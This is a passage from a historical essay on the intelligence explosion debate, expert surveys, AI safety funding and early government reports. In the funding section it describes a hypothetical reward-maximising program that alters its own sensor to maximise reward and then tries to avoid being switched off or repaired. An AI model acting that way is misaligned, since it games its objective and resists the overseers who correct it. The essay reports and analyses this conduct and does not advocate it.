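In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of Bostrom. Khatchadourian described Bostrom's fear as an evolutionary one, that a more intelligent competitor would outmatch humanity as humans had outmatched gorillas. Readers could easily picture this outcome, but they learned less about the steps leading to it. The profile also included people who disagreed about the timing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bostrom that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

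Short reports used the vocabulary of self-improving AI without explaining the mechanism. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an "intelligence explosion", which he explained as Vinge's idea that "accelerating technological change would inevitably lead to machine intelligence" equal to and then beyond that of people. This explanation uses Good's phrase and credits Vinge, but it is much closer to Kurzweil's argument. It leaves out the machine that designs a better machine, and "inevitably" is stronger than anything Vinge claimed, since he had described how the process might never start. A 2015 article in the same paper, which Fast and Horvitz quote, described Musk and Hawking's nearer-term worry as machines that make decisions like humans but have no morality. That worry does not depend on programs improving themselves.

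*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) tried to correct some of this for policy makers. It separated "pulp" singularities from hypotheses that scientists could examine, and stressed that the danger came from a machine's indifference to people, not from malevolence. The image of the malevolent machine persisted, however. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that half the ride-share drivers he told about his work on AI replied, "Oh, like Skynet!"

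### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Researchers and technologists had been answering the popular version of the idea since at least October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They were replying to Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. In the passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, Allen argued that trends in computing "will work until they don't", and that faster computers would not be enough anyway. He said that people would also have to write more intelligent software, which required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

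Allen expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake", by which he meant that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out his argument as three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. A copy would need a good theory of how the brain's parts behave, and work on building from scratch was not speeding up.

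Kurzweil replied that individual technologies do reach their limits but that others replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also thought Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. He argued that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, too little to specify each of its roughly 100 trillion connections separately. Most of the wiring must therefore consist of repeated patterns, which researchers can learn once and reuse.

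The point about repetition is sound, but a short description can still be hard to find. The key to a modern cipher, for example, can be 32 bytes long, and nobody can guess it. AI Impacts found that Allen had given too little evidence to judge whether progress was too slow, because he offered no comparable measures of how far researchers had come and how far they had to go.

One of Allen's premises, that AI developers would first need a theory of human cognition, has since failed. Developers built the language models of the 2020s without one, by training large neural networks on text. The brake may still exist, but it matters more for what happens after the first human-level machine than for when that machine arrives. A machine that does research would face the same growing mass of specialised knowledge as people do, but it would not need twenty-five years of school first, and once it had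 learned a field, its owners could copy it. The brake would therefore probably slow machines less than people. Bostrom had left open how much less, a question he discussed under the name "recalcitrance".

### Toby Walsh on diminishing returns

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), an AI researcher in Sydney, expected AI to exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He also pointed out that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Intelligence that doubles every year on one scale rises by equal steps on a logarithmic one, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

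Like McDermott in his reply to Chalmers, Walsh argued that ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. He thought AI research had usually followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later.

In reply, Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. In the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, every term is smaller than the last, yet the sum eventually passes any number. This refutes the claim that diminishing gains must be bounded, but it does little to support an intelligence explosion, because the sum grows very slowly. It takes 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 terms to pass 10. If the gains followed this series and every redesign took a month, the machine would need about a thousand years to reach ten times its first gain. An explosion would also require the redesigns to come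 faster and faster, which is a separate assumption.

In Walsh's second version, the machine keeps improving, but the problem gets harder faster. Suppose that designing a machine of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work. A team of intelligence 1 does 4 units of work to design a machine of intelligence 2. In the same time, that machine can do twice as much work, or 8 units, which is enough to design a successor of intelligence √8, about 2.8. The next two machines have intelligence of about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never reaches 4.

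That calculation assumes that every machine starts its design from scratch. If it can instead keep the existing design and do only the extra work, the same rule allows intelligence to rise steadily and without limit, by between 1.5 and 2 in every round. Exponential growth requires the total work to rise only in proportion to *N*. Whether progress stops, continues steadily or accelerates therefore depends on how quickly the difficulty rises and how much of the old work is reusable. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy had measurements of these factors.

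Another objection, which Walsh considered among the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made programs much better at recognising speech and objects, but the improvements to deep learning itself had all come from people. Walsh quoted Chalmers's remark that once machine learning produces human-level AI, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, and asked why anyone should expect this. He argued that people can learn chess or French but find it very hard to become better at learning in general.

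Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in every field, including AI research, so it will manage to improve itself if improvement is possible. But he admitted that this condition was speculative and called the objection probably the strongest of Walsh's. Walsh's observation about deep learning was accurate for 2016, but it concerned speech and image recognition programs, which nobody had built to do research. It therefore gave little reason to think that a program built for research would fail.

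Some arguments in the exchange were weaker. Walsh reused Vinge's example of a dog that would not learn chess however fast it thought, as evidence that speed alone doesn't make computers intelligent. Vinge had used the same dog to show how far a new kind of mind might surpass ours, so the example can support either side, depending on whether the dog represents computers or people. Yampolskiy suggested that a dog might play decently after thousands of years of training, but nobody can test this. Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when scientists keep finding that people are nothing special. The obvious answer is that people currently design AI, so the threshold that matters is the ability to do that work, which could be above or below the general human level.

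Yampolskiy had published nearly the same objections a year before Walsh's paper, but he still leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen. Two people could accept the same arguments and reach different conclusions because none of the arguments was quantified. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter called Walsh's case "far from conclusive" and reported little consensus on what would follow the creation of AGI.

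### What a program can't improve by itself

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked with Bostrom's own relation, in which there is no explosion if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. He looked for something that would make it rise, and chose prediction as his test, because an agent needs to predict the world whatever its goal is. His model agent holds a set of hypotheses, gives each a starting probability, called a prior, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. Such an agent has four ways to improve:

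- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could use better priors, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, since anything it learned from would count as data.
- It can get more informative data, which means interacting with the outside world, so the difficulty depends on what that world is like.

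Benthall concluded from this that a program could not improve itself very much by rewriting its own code. It would need more hardware and data, and people can see and regulate both. He recommended that anyone worried about AI focus on policies governing who may store and use data.

Benthall conceded that the argument was not decisive. Its main gap is that he showed accuracy and speed have limits, but not how close to them a human-level program would be. If its code ran a thousand times slower than the hardware allowed, rewriting the code could still improve it enormously before the limit mattered. The claim about priors holds inside the model more than outside it. The structure of a neural network works much like a prior, and engineers choose it before training by trying many structures on data, which a program could also do.

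His practical point is stronger. A machine that needs outside computers and data has to buy, borrow or steal them, which gives other people some chance to notice. Bostrom had worried about a takeoff that could happen without anyone noticing anything unusual, but that scenario depends on large gains from software alone.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, went further than Benthall in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, denying that intelligence belongs to a brain or a program in isolation. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

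Chollet began with a theorem known as "no free lunch", which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only skill at particular problems. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting coin tosses that goes back to the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

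(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads in a row, for example, tails still gets 1/6. Averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, this rule does no better than guessing. But it does well with a coin of any bias in a world where a coin that has favoured heads tends to keep favouring heads. A person does better still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule cannot detect. "General" can therefore mean good at the many kinds of order found in the real world. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it averages over worlds that have no order at all.

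Chollet's better argument was that intelligence can grow only together with a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up without human company don't acquire language or normal human abilities, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He also argued that if the brain were what limits human achievement, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they don't. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve about what a clever person does now.

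Yudkowsky thought that differences between people were the wrong evidence, since all human brains have nearly the same design. As in his debate with Hanson, he pointed to chimpanzees, whose limits gave no clue that humans would reach the Moon. He also cited DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which had just taught itself Go by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games. It had surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries, something no single person could have done, however gifted.

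AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that a learner needs human culture to go beyond it. But Go is unusual because its rules are exact, a game takes almost no time on a computer, and the winner is always clear, so DeepMind could simulate the program's entire environment. A program testing a drug would have to wait for results from patients. Some AI research resembles Go, because an experiment on a small network runs on a computer and returns a score, but other AI research needs expensive hardware and months of training. Chollet and Yudkowsky were both right about some problems, and the speed of self-improvement depends on whether most AI research resembles Go.

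Yudkowsky came close to saying this. He agreed that any learner needs some experience, and objected only to the conclusion that it needs so much that everything slows down. He imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, because experiments would hold them up. He had no data for the figure of 50, but it shows that he expected a dramatic result even if most of the extra speed was wasted.

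Chollet also said that recursive self-improvement is not new. People use better tools to make better tools, and empires use their power to gain more power. He argued that scientific progress has still been roughly linear, because some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. That is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex real system grows exponentially, but an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blamed bureaucracy and expected a single machine to avoid that problem.

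Jebari and Lundborg (2018) developed the same argument in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, which distinguished intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and technology. Human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. They inferred that machines would overtake people in techne over a prolonged period, and that human organisations could keep control of them. Thorstad later made bottlenecks one of his main objections. *Summary* argues that if AI progress needs better search, computation and storage, among other things, the part that is hardest to speed up will determine how fast AI improves.

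In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky also changed the terms of the debate. He wrote that he would now speak of "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further work on it. He counted recursive self-improvement as only one contribution to this. AlphaGo Zero had improved very fast without redesigning itself, so an argument against seed AI no longer ruled out a sudden jump in ability.

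### Asking the researchers

Journalists who could not judge these arguments wanted to know what experts thought, and for some time the answer depended on who chose the experts. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post by the writer Ramez Naam, noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted some people who were. They included Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and said that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of researchers who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk, limited to professors with highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry. The two lists showed that eminent people disagreed, but not how many held each view.

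Etzioni tried to count them in 2016. He wrote to 193 fellows of the AAAI, the association behind the Asilomar panel, gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they expected people to achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent:

| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
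| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* with the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, although he had asked them when it would arrive, not whether it was a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that *Superintelligence* was influential because of Bostrom's explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed, rather than because of surveys about when such AI would arrive.

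Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni cited the group who gave that answer as evidence that researchers were calm, but it included Russell, one of the best-known worried researchers. Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years would have put him in the same group, although he rejected the intelligence explosion. The answer "more than 25 years" is therefore almost no evidence of whether a researcher expected an intelligence explosion.

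In 2016, Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts were already running a better survey with Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They gave each participant a random selection of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They approached people who had presented work at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. Everitt and colleagues report that the respondents' median estimate for when AI would do every task better than human workers was 2061.

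Unlike Etzioni, Grace and her colleagues also asked what would happen after machines reached that level. Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that machines would be vastly better than people at everything two years later, and 20 per cent that the world's rate of technological progress would rise explosively within those two years.

These answers fit Markoff's statement that most researchers discounted an intelligence explosion, since most respondents thought a very fast one improbable. But few people would ignore a one-in-ten chance of it, and Thorstad, who argues against the hypothesis, counts "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers among its supporters. Answers also varied widely around the median. When asked about machines becoming vastly better than people within two years, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25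 per cent or more.

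## What the idea did to funding, 2000 to 2021

Donors funded work on self-improving AI long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about it. From 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute told the US tax authorities that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The idea almost certainly affected funding in those years, because it was the official purpose of every donation. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose kept some mention of self-modification or self-improvement until 2013. The institute, by then called MIRI, replaced this with the broader aim of ensuring that "smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact".

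The sums were small. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he or his foundation kept giving until 2015. His first investment in DeepMind was more than twenty times as large as that match. In 2009 the institute reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803, which was more than Thiel's match. Five years after that match, Tallinn and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, offered to match donations up to $125,000. Several larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010, so something other than the intelligence explosion may have first attracted them.

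By 2015 MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, soon became the field's largest funder.

### Musk's gift and a sceptic's change of mind

In January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about ten times MIRI's annual budget. The institute invited researchers to apply, a panel of experts chose among them, and Open Philanthropy added money. The evidence for Musk's motive is his public warnings and the timing of the gift, just after the Puerto Rico meeting. But the money paid for the research described in the open letter, and that research did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

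Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained his reasons more fully in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He recalls first hearing Yudkowsky's views in 2007. He found them interesting, but few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the institute. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that most researchers had not thought about the subject.

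Karnofsky says that the "most dramatic update" came from *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He skimmed the book before its release, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's but more clearly put, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. The Puerto Rico meeting then persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He learned mostly from how other people responded to the book, and he doesn't mention Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff as a reason.

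This is the best evidence that the idea, or at least the book that presented it, influenced where a large sum of money went. But it is one man's recollection, and he was already leaning that way in June 2014, when he wrote that the lack of activity on AI risk was probably unjustified and that, if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

Self-improvement had only a small part in the official case for funding. The foundation's 2015 investigation had summarised Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff. A year later, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* based the case instead on the dangers that people might misuse a very powerful technology or that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal. Rapid and unexpected progress could make both dangers worse by leaving less time to prepare. Karnofsky thought such progress might come from a few insights with very general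 uses, and he didn't mention machines that redesign themselves.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within twenty years. He defined this as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns AI's effect on society, not how the AI becomes so capable, so a donor could accept it while rejecting Good's argument entirely.

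Before committing himself, Karnofsky asked to talk to 35 AI researchers he didn't know well, and 25 agreed. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, though a few prominent researchers he thought might be sceptical had declined. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question.

### A small field beside a large industry

Seb Farquhar estimated the field's total spending in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted organisations that explicitly worked on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines:

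| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute accounted for nearly all the 2014 spending. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had a programme of this kind. Farquhar assumed that universities spent none of their Future of Life Institute grants in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2016, because money takes months to pass through university offices. He also valued each company researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, so when someone left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI, his estimate of the field's spending rose even if its output didn't.

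Farquhar started his account with the publication of *Superintelligence*, and the growth does follow the book. The timing alone doesn't show that the book caused the growth, since interest in AI of every kind was rising in those years. Karnofsky's account does connect the two for one important donor.

In 2016 investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups, according to provisional data from AI Impacts, and the amount had been growing by around 50 per cent a year. They invested about $760 for every dollar spent on AI safety. The real gap was wider, because the $5 billion leaves out what companies such as Google spent on their own research.

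The figures for later years are harder to compare. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million by 2023, or some $48 million a year from 2017. The second-largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends mainly Tallinn's money, gave about $53 million from 2019. If investment in start-ups had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about $38 billion in 2021. Open Philanthropy's average annual grants would then have been little more than 0.1 per cent of that investment, about the same proportion as in 2016. This projection is only illustrative, but it suggests that safety spending could multiply several times without catching up.

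Some of the growth had little to do with arguments about AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* links a series of donations to MIRI in 2017 to high cryptocurrency prices. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, and several anonymous Ethereum investors among its largest donors. They may have chosen MIRI because they believed in its cause, but the price of their holdings probably explains much of when they gave and how much.

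### OpenAI and the charge of speeding up the race

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that did not need to make a financial return. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could greatly benefit or damage society and that its arrival was hard to predict, but they did not mention an intelligence explosion.

Some of the OpenAI founders' emails became public in 2024 during Musk's legal dispute with the company. In one, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Rivalry with Google was therefore a stated reason for founding OpenAI. Altman's fear of superhuman AI, which he had blogged about earlier that year, made the rivalry seem urgent.

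The intelligence explosion comes up more directly in an email from January 2016, just after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, considered a fast takeoff in which openly published work helps someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He concluded that the laboratory should share less of its science as it got closer to success, and Musk agreed. The idea therefore affected how the founders thought about secrecy, but the email doesn't show that it was why they started the laboratory.

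Hope of profit is harder to find in the founding documents, and donors to a non-profit receive no shares. It became visible in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Musk donated $1 billion with Thiel, Altman and others. That was the total the backers had pledged, not necessarily what OpenAI received.

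In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. One year's instalment nearly equalled the $10.5 million that Farquhar had just forecast for the entire field. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but the foundation proposed general support instead, with a seat on the board for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also reasoned that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

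Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had therefore taken advice on AI from employees of the organisation it was about to fund, though these ties don't show that the grant was a mistake.

Critics objected at once. In the discussion under Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, one participant said it would be a pleasant surprise if the grant had rescued a good safety programme that was otherwise hard to fund, but that the foundation's explanation would then be a "gross misrepresentation". Campos and Schiff report a more serious charge, that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development the donors feared.

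Campos and Schiff credit the main reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* to Moskovitz, who saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would more likely have raised money from investors sooner than 2019. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a very impressive model.

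With those numbers, $30 million buys thirty draws, which give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. If OpenAI could already afford a hundred draws, thirty more would raise its chance from about 63 to 73 per cent. If it could call in the full $1 billion, the extra thirty would make almost no difference. The effect of the grant therefore depends on how much of the pledge the backers would have paid, and nobody in the exchange had evidence of that.

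The wider claim is that warnings about superintelligence hastened the race. The emails are good evidence that fear of what AI might become helped create one more well-funded competitor. Fear also helped create a second, Anthropic. Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team, left with colleagues to start it in 2021. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports.

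OpenAI probably brought some advances in AI forward by adding a competitor with money and talented staff, but this is an inference, and nobody has a good way to estimate by how much. Google had bought DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI began. OpenAI built its first GPT language model in 2018 on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published the year before, and other companies could have done the same.

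### What the grants paid for

Very little of the money went to work on self-improvement. MIRI was the most obvious place for such work, and its 2016 budget of $1.75 million was about 27 per cent of Farquhar's total for that year. That share is an upper limit, because self-improvement was only one of MIRI's subjects and MIRI had dropped it from its official purpose three years earlier. MIRI kept growing, and by July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

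Most of the new technical work was about general reliability. Karnofsky's list of promising problems included teaching AI systems what people value, making their reasoning easier to understand, and keeping them dependable in unfamiliar conditions. He explained in detail how a program that learns by maximising a reward signal might discover that it can alter its own sensor to report the highest possible reward, and then try to avoid being switched off or repaired. This tampering would not make the program any better at designing AI, so the problem matters even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

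Strategy and policy received less attention. In 2016 spending on strategy rose by about 20 per cent, while the field's total doubled. Farquhar suspected funders found it harder to specify what such work should be. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to Bostrom's institute in March 2017. The speed of takeoff was one of the institute's interests, but the grant was for general support.

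| Purpose | Example | Link with self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of superhuman AI | MIRI | Direct for part of the work |
| General reliability | Future of Life Institute's technical grants | Useful with or without it |
| Strategy and policy | Future of Humanity Institute | One consideration among many |
| Influence over a laboratory | OpenAI | None required |

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in August 2016, belongs with the work on reliability. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes Open Philanthropy's grant for it partly to the Future of Life Institute having won Karnofsky over. Karnofsky's account of the Puerto Rico meeting supports this, so the link between the warnings and the funding of a university centre is unusually well documented.

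Other new centres had different origins. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists Russell's centre alongside the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Counting new institutes would therefore overstate the effect of the fear of superintelligence.

### From money to a community

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied how this field sustains itself in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the researchers looked at four areas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety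 research, and prize competitions.

Career advisers and student groups recruit people into the community. On forums such as LessWrong, recruits find things to read, colleagues, and somewhere to publish. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give them a sense of how urgent the work is, and sponsors offer prizes for answers to questions they have chosen. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring the ideas with them. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that this gives the community a continuing influence on the public debate about AI.

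In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its grant-makers, gives the results. Respondents named university groups most often (25 per cent), then the career adviser 80,000 Hours (20 per cent). Eleven per cent named Yudkowsky's writing and 4 per cent named Bostrom's. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the grant-maker's team was funding.

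These answers suggest that paid programmes had become a more common way into the field than the texts that started it, though the two overlap. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The survey's obvious weakness is that it left out people who went through the same groups and chose other work. The funder also picked the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants.

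Members of the community had noticed some of the dangers. In 2016 Karnofsky listed the risk that his advisers and the effective altruism movement formed an "echo chamber", though he didn't consider it a fatal objection. Others defend the insularity as a way to work quickly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for research on the newest models. Transformer gets most of its money from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

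The AI researcher David Krueger gave less flattering explanations there. Safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish in the usual places because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds directly to Ahmed and her colleagues. It accepts their account of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, but objects that they set no minimum standards for research. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and let outsiders check their claims. That would help with claims about existing systems, but outsiders still had very little to check in predictions about an intelligence explosion.

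Campos and Schiff also describe a less uniform community than the "monoculture" some critics see. Its members disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, whether progress will be sudden, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic have done more good than harm. Funders can't easily settle these disputes by looking at results, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, nothing shows which grant prevented it.

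## The idea in government documents, 2016 to 2021

Some of the donor-funded institutes were soon giving evidence to governments, which began publishing reports on AI in 2016. Several of these reports mention superintelligence, but a mention doesn't commit a government to anything. A three-step scale helps to compare the reports. At the lowest step, officials mention the idea. At the middle step, they ask somebody to study or monitor it. At the highest, they require a company or agency to do something about it.

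From August 2016, American aviation regulators required licensed people flying small drones for work to keep them in sight, fly only in daylight and go no higher than 400 feet. Anybody could tell whether an operator had broken these rules.

### The White House report

On 12 October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It followed five public workshops and a request for information that drew 161 responses. The report stated Good's argument accurately in one sentence, which ends with machines that "race far ahead of humans". A footnote added that such an intelligence explosion might not be possible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed human intelligence. Short newspaper reports usually left out this distinction between superhuman machines and an intelligence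 explosion.

The council then judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Work on the security, privacy and safety of existing systems would build the skills needed for more capable ones.

This works for policies that are useful in both cases, but not for one that makes sense only if the fears are justified, such as Altman's 2015 suggestion that a person approve each round of self-improvement. The council could set such policies aside because it thought general AI, or AGI, was decades away. But another of its footnotes cites a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

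The National Science and Technology Council did hedge against being wrong about the date. It recommended that a government subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that companies warn the government if a milestone was close, though no company had to. The council also noted that competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow. Sutskever had privately proposed such secrecy for OpenAI nine months earlier.

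Officials had asked researchers how they would recognise that general AI was approaching. Some researchers suggested a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the cleaning in a house. Others suggested a single method that replaced the separate methods then in use, or a system that could use what it learned from translating Spanish to write poetry in Russian. None of these milestones was the ability to do AI research, which is the threshold that matters in Good's argument and which a machine might reach while still being unable to clean a house.

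MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the public responses. Huw Price, a founder of the existential risk centre at Cambridge, told officials about Good's papers, including how Good used the economist John Maynard Keynes as a benchmark for the worth of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom's institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics: supervising systems when feedback is scarce, interrupting them safely, stopping them from exploiting badly written goals, and working out what their users want.

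The AAAI, whose panel had been sceptical in 2009, replied that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI, arguing that they assume machines can become sentient, though neither Good nor Bostrom had relied on that assumption.

In the passages MIRI selected, Bostrom's institute asked only for research. The sceptics at the AAAI came closer to asking for rules. They suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and gave high-speed trading as an example of the danger.

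President Obama discussed the subject in *Wired* that month. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes his remark that most people worry about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he mentioned Musk's concern about superintelligent machines and saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If general intelligence was three or five decades away, he said, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". They might be able to do that in a slow takeoff, but probably not in the fast one that Bostrom feared.

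MIRI called the White House report "very promising". The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy liked it for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the report "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". That isn't quite right, since the council had explained those concerns and asked for monitoring. But both sides could praise the report's policy because it was the same whether or not the fears were justified.

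### Evidence to the House of Commons

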